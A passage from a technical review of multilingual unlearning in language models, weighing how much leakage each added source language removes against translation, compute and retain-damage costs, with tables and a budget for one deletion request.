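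Before the first run, the engineer should divide the held-out languages into two groups. The engineer can use one group to choose the method, source languages and stopping point. If COVER selects the source languages, any language whose harmless text it uses belongs in this group. The other group should stay unused until the model is final, because repeated adjustments to improve the Russian score, for example, would make that score a poor indicator of forgetting in languages that nobody checked. Each group should include a language from every row of the table.

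## What each added language costs

An engineer who finds a leak in Russian can add Russian forget examples and train again, but someone has to translate and check the forget set for each added language. Training may take longer, and so may the search for good settings or for the best set of languages. The model may also lose more of what it should keep. These four drawbacks grow at very different rates as languages are added, and the benefit of another language depends on how many the run already has.

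### How much access each language removes

Skow and colleagues ran SimNPO on each of their nine six-language models, using all 41 sets of one, two or three source languages. The table gives residual access, in percent, in the languages without forget examples. Each of the first three columns of figures is an average over all sets of one size. All figures come from a single training order.

| Languages | Model | One source | Two sources | Three sources | Best pair | Worst set of three |
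|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script-diverse | Aya | 79.3 | 57.0 | 38.3 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| | Qwen | 81.5 | 58.9 | 36.6 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| | Llama | 86.4 | 70.1 | 51.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Latin-script | Aya | 71.9 | 39.8 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 28.8 |
| | Qwen | 77.8 | 47.9 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 41.0 |
| | Llama | 84.5 | 53.0 | 28.2 | 39.6 | 51.5 |
| Low-resource | Aya | 84.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 61.3 |
| | Qwen | 87.1 | 72.8 | 36.3 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
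| | Llama | 87.5 | 67.2 | 46.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |

Across the nine models, average residual access was 82 percent with one source language, 59 percent with two and 36 percent with three. The first language removed about 18 points, the second 24 and the third 22. Larger sets of source languages leave fewer languages to test, but this doesn't distort the averages, because each of the six languages counts equally at every set size.

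The gain from adding a third language is probably somewhat overstated. For all nine models, three-language sets did better in this training order than on average across the five orders. The overall five-order average was 41 percent, so if the figures for one and two languages are typical, the third language removes closer to 18 points.

Diminishing returns are clearer when the average includes the source languages. Assuming the stopping rule leaves about 5 percent of the access in those languages, average access over all six languages would be about 69 percent with one source language, 41 percent with two, 21 percent with three and 5 percent with six. The second language would remove 29 points and the third 20, but the last three only about 5 each.

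Unlearning in more languages doesn't guarantee more forgetting. For every model, the worst set of three languages left more access than the best pair, whether the sets of three are measured by single-order figures or five-order averages. English alone, usually the best single source, even beat some larger sets that excluded English. In the low-resource Llama model, unlearning in Hindi and Nepali left 93.2 percent of the access in the other four languages, and adding Arabic still left 74.6 percent in the other three. English alone left 73.7 percent in the other five. The comparison isn't exact because the test languages differ between these runs, but an engineer could clearly pay for three translations and gain little.

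### One, three and six languages

Skow and colleagues also judged the answers the models generated after unlearning in English alone, in a well-chosen set of three languages, and in all six. The table averages the results over the nine models. Retain damage is the fall in the probability of correct answers about retained facts, in percentage points.

| Source languages | Full leakage (%) | Gibberish on forget questions (%) | Retain damage (points) |
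|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Best set of three | 19.6 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| All six | 13.7 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

Going from one language to three lowered full leakage by 35.7 points, or about 18 per added language. Going from three to six lowered it by another 5.9 points, or about 2 per added language. Gibberish rose by 4.0 points in that second step, so up to two thirds of that step's improvement in leakage could come from answers that turned into nonsense.

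The three-language result is better than an engineer should expect, because Skow and colleagues picked each model's set after seeing how all 20 sets had performed. COVER has to predict a good set in advance, and the sets it chose leaked about 25.5 percent on average for the script-diverse models. From that rate, adding the last three languages would reduce leakage by more than 5.9 points.

Skow and colleagues argue against unlearning in every language partly because it damages retained facts more. Their figures support this only in comparison with the set of three languages, which had an unfair advantage on this measure because they chose it under a limit on retain damage. An average set of three would be a fairer comparison, but they don't report its retain damage here.

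The difference from English-only unlearning is 0.1 points, which is negligible for a test with 50 retained facts per language. The large amount of damage from English-only unlearning is more surprising. If the retain examples were also only in English, nothing in the training protected retained facts in the other five languages. Adding languages would then have protected some of those facts while also causing more forgetting, which would explain why the two effects roughly cancel out.

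The evidence that unlearning in all six languages harms the model's writing is stronger, since it produced gibberish more than five times as often as unlearning in English alone. But that figure covers only questions about the forgotten authors, so a user who asks about anything else may never see the problem.

### Training time

Training on six languages need not take six times as long as training on one. The all-six runs reached their stopping point after 75 to 125 updates, although Skow and colleagues allowed up to 600. The first 50 updates were a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, so a large part of each run would have been the same length with any number of languages. Skow and colleagues don't say how many updates the English-only runs took, so the exact saving is unknown.

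Choi and colleagues similarly describe LingTea as about as fast as unlearning a single language, because each batch has 32 texts regardless of the number of languages. Unlearning ten languages one at a time takes ten runs. However, their argument is about the work per pass over the data, and the separate runs removed more from BLOOM.

Neither paper reports how many hours its runs took, and Farashah and colleagues don't either. The most specific hardware information comes from Hwang and colleagues, who ran all the *μ²-Bench* experiments on one A6000, a workstation graphics card. Their larger model has 12 billion parameters, so multilingual unlearning at this scale doesn't require a data centre.

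A six-language run of 125 updates uses 2,000 forget examples. If it also uses 2,000 retain examples, and every example has the maximum length of 768 tokens, the run processes about 3.1 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a 4-billion-parameter model would need about $7.4\times10^{16}$ operations, or roughly 12 minutes on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second. TOFU's questions and answers are much shorter than 768 tokens, so the training itself should take less time.

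Testing adds to this, and it does grow with the number of languages. The stopping rule uses 100 forget facts in each source language, so each checkpoint takes 100 passes through the model with one language and 600 with six.

In experiments, the comparison model requires far more training than the unlearning does. For six languages, this model, a retain-only oracle, trains on 21,600 question-and-answer pairs over five passes, or 108,000 examples, at least 54 times the number of forget examples in the unlearning run. Hwang and colleagues also train their oracle in the held-out languages, so even a language without forget examples can add to the training an experiment requires. A company handling a real request would avoid this training because it would have no oracle.

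### More facts in more languages

Extra training may not help if the forget set is too large. When Choi and colleagues raised the number of forget sentences from 32 to as many as 128 in ten languages, forgetting stalled, although performance on other text stayed stable.

The researchers attribute the difficulty to the number of languages, but their test can't confirm this because it varied only the number of sentences. A better test would compare 128 sentences in ten languages (1,280 texts) with 1,280 different English sentences. If the English set proved just as hard, the problem would be the total amount of text, and adding translations would be no worse than adding any other text.

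The limit isn't universal either. Skow and colleagues used a six-language forget set of 2,400 texts, almost twice as many, and all nine models met the stopping rule. But they trained until the model had forgotten enough and accepted the damage to its performance on other text, whereas Choi and colleagues tuned their runs to protect that performance and accepted whatever forgetting that allowed. A larger multilingual forget set may always force a choice between sufficient forgetting and performance on other text.

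### Searching for settings and languages

A single run is quick, but finding good settings can take many runs. Choi and colleagues searched over five learning rates, two warm-up settings, four retain set sizes and three weights for the retain loss, which makes 120 combinations for each model. Tuning ten languages separately would raise that to 1,200.

Settings that work for one model may not suit another. The best learning rate for the smallest XGLM model was $5\times10^{-4}$, about 17 times the best rate for both BLOOM models, $3\times10^{-5}$. An engineer who keeps the same model can reuse its settings as a starting point.

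The number of runs needed to choose the languages by trial and error grows much faster. Ranking six languages individually took Skow and colleagues 18 runs per model, one for each language in each of three training orders. Testing all 20 sets of three languages in five orders took 100. The next table extends these counts to longer lists of candidates. COVER chooses a set using only 200 passes through the model for each candidate language, with no unlearning runs.

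| Candidate languages | Runs to rank single languages | Sets of three | Runs to test every set | Passes for COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 20 | 100 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 30 | 120 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,140 | 5,700 | 4,000 |

A pass without training takes roughly a third as much computing as a training example, so COVER's 1,200 passes should take about a minute by the earlier estimate. The 100 runs would take about 20 hours. That is practical for a small model, and a company could repeat it for an important request. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 2,000 processor-hours for the same search.

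The learned version of COVER was trained on data from 900 earlier runs, which would take about 180 hours at this rate. Fixed coverage does not need those runs and usually chose the same languages.

The main objection to trial and error is the cost of translation rather than computing. Testing all 20 sets requires forget examples in all six languages, so the engineer has to pay for the translations that a three-language budget was supposed to save. Trial and error makes sense only if the result will guide later requests, or if using fewer languages protects the model enough to justify the search.

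### Damage outside the source languages

Unlearning can harm a language that had no part in the training. Farashah and colleagues measured this harm as the rise in perplexity on 500 sentences of ordinary web text in each of ten languages. In four of their ten single-language runs, perplexity rose most in a language other than the one they had unlearned in. Unlearning in English or French harmed Indonesian most, unlearning in Hindi harmed Farsi most, and unlearning in Korean harmed Japanese most.

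The harm to other languages depends heavily on the unlearning method. After English unlearning, the probability of retained answers in the other nine languages fell by an average of 8 points with GradDiff and 1 point with NPO. Some of that difference is because NPO unlearns less, but an engineer who can't accept harm to other languages might still gain more from using a milder method than from dropping a source language.

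All of these runs used one source language, so they don't show what a second or third would add. Skow and colleagues varied the number of languages but measured retain damage only in the six languages in which the models had learned the facts, not in others such as Korean or Polish.

After Choi and colleagues unlearned in ten languages at once, their 3-billion-parameter models did about as well as before on five multilingual tests of reasoning and language understanding. These results suggest that general ability held up, but such tests can miss a decline in fluency. On the translated sentences outside the forget set, BLOOM's perplexity rose from 295 to 467 in Swahili and from 120 to 185 in Telugu.

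Adding languages doesn't necessarily increase the damage to other languages. In Lizzo and Heck's runs on Llama 4, unlearning with all the other languages as sources reduced utility in Hindi less than unlearning with English alone, although those sources probably included romanised Hindi.

### A budget for one deletion request

This budget is for 400 English question-and-answer pairs and a model whose users mostly write in six languages. It assumes that the engineer tests 100 facts in each held-out language and that a native speaker takes one minute to check each translated pair. The leakage and gibberish rates come from the comparison above, so the three-language column assumes an unusually good choice of languages.

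| | English only | English and two others | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget pairs to translate for training | 0 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Test pairs to translate for held-out languages | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| Checking time | 8 hours | 18 hours | 33 hours |
| Language selection with COVER | None | 1,200 passes | None |
| Language selection by testing every set | None | 100 runs | None |
| Unlearning runs, joint training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
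| Unlearning runs, one language at a time | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Full leaks among 2,400 answers | 1,327 | 470 | 329 |
| Gibberish among 2,400 answers | 74 | 310 | 406 |

Checking is the largest item in each column. Skow and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Farashah and colleagues don't report what their translations cost, so the prices here are assumptions. At one cent per machine translation and $30 per hour of checking, the three options would cost about $255, $560 and $1,020, of which machine translation would be only $5 to $20. Checking a sample, as Farashah and colleagues did with 100 items per language, would reduce the cost for all six languages to about $270 but could miss occasional errors.

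Moving from one language to three would add 10 hours of checking and prevent 857 complete leaks. Moving from three to six would add another 15 hours and prevent 141 more, but it would also produce 96 more gibberish answers. The value of that last step depends on the request. Preventing 141 leaks of a home address could easily justify two days of work, but if the request concerns a minor biographical detail, the engineer might prefer to keep the model's answers readable.

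The engineer has to translate more forget pairs if the best set doesn't include English. For Aya, for example, COVER selected Japanese, Spanish and Chinese, which would require 1,200 translated pairs instead of 800. COVER also requires harmless text in all six languages, but the engineer can reuse it for later requests. Training on all six would require retain text in those languages anyway.

Most requests would be much smaller than this one. A request about one TOFU author would have 20 pairs. Translating those into five languages makes 100 pairs, and a native speaker of each language could check the 20 in their language in 20 minutes. Finding the five readers and testing the model would probably take longer than checking the translations. Handling several people's requests together would spread that work across them, as long as the combined forget set stays small enough for the model to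 forget it without writing nonsense.
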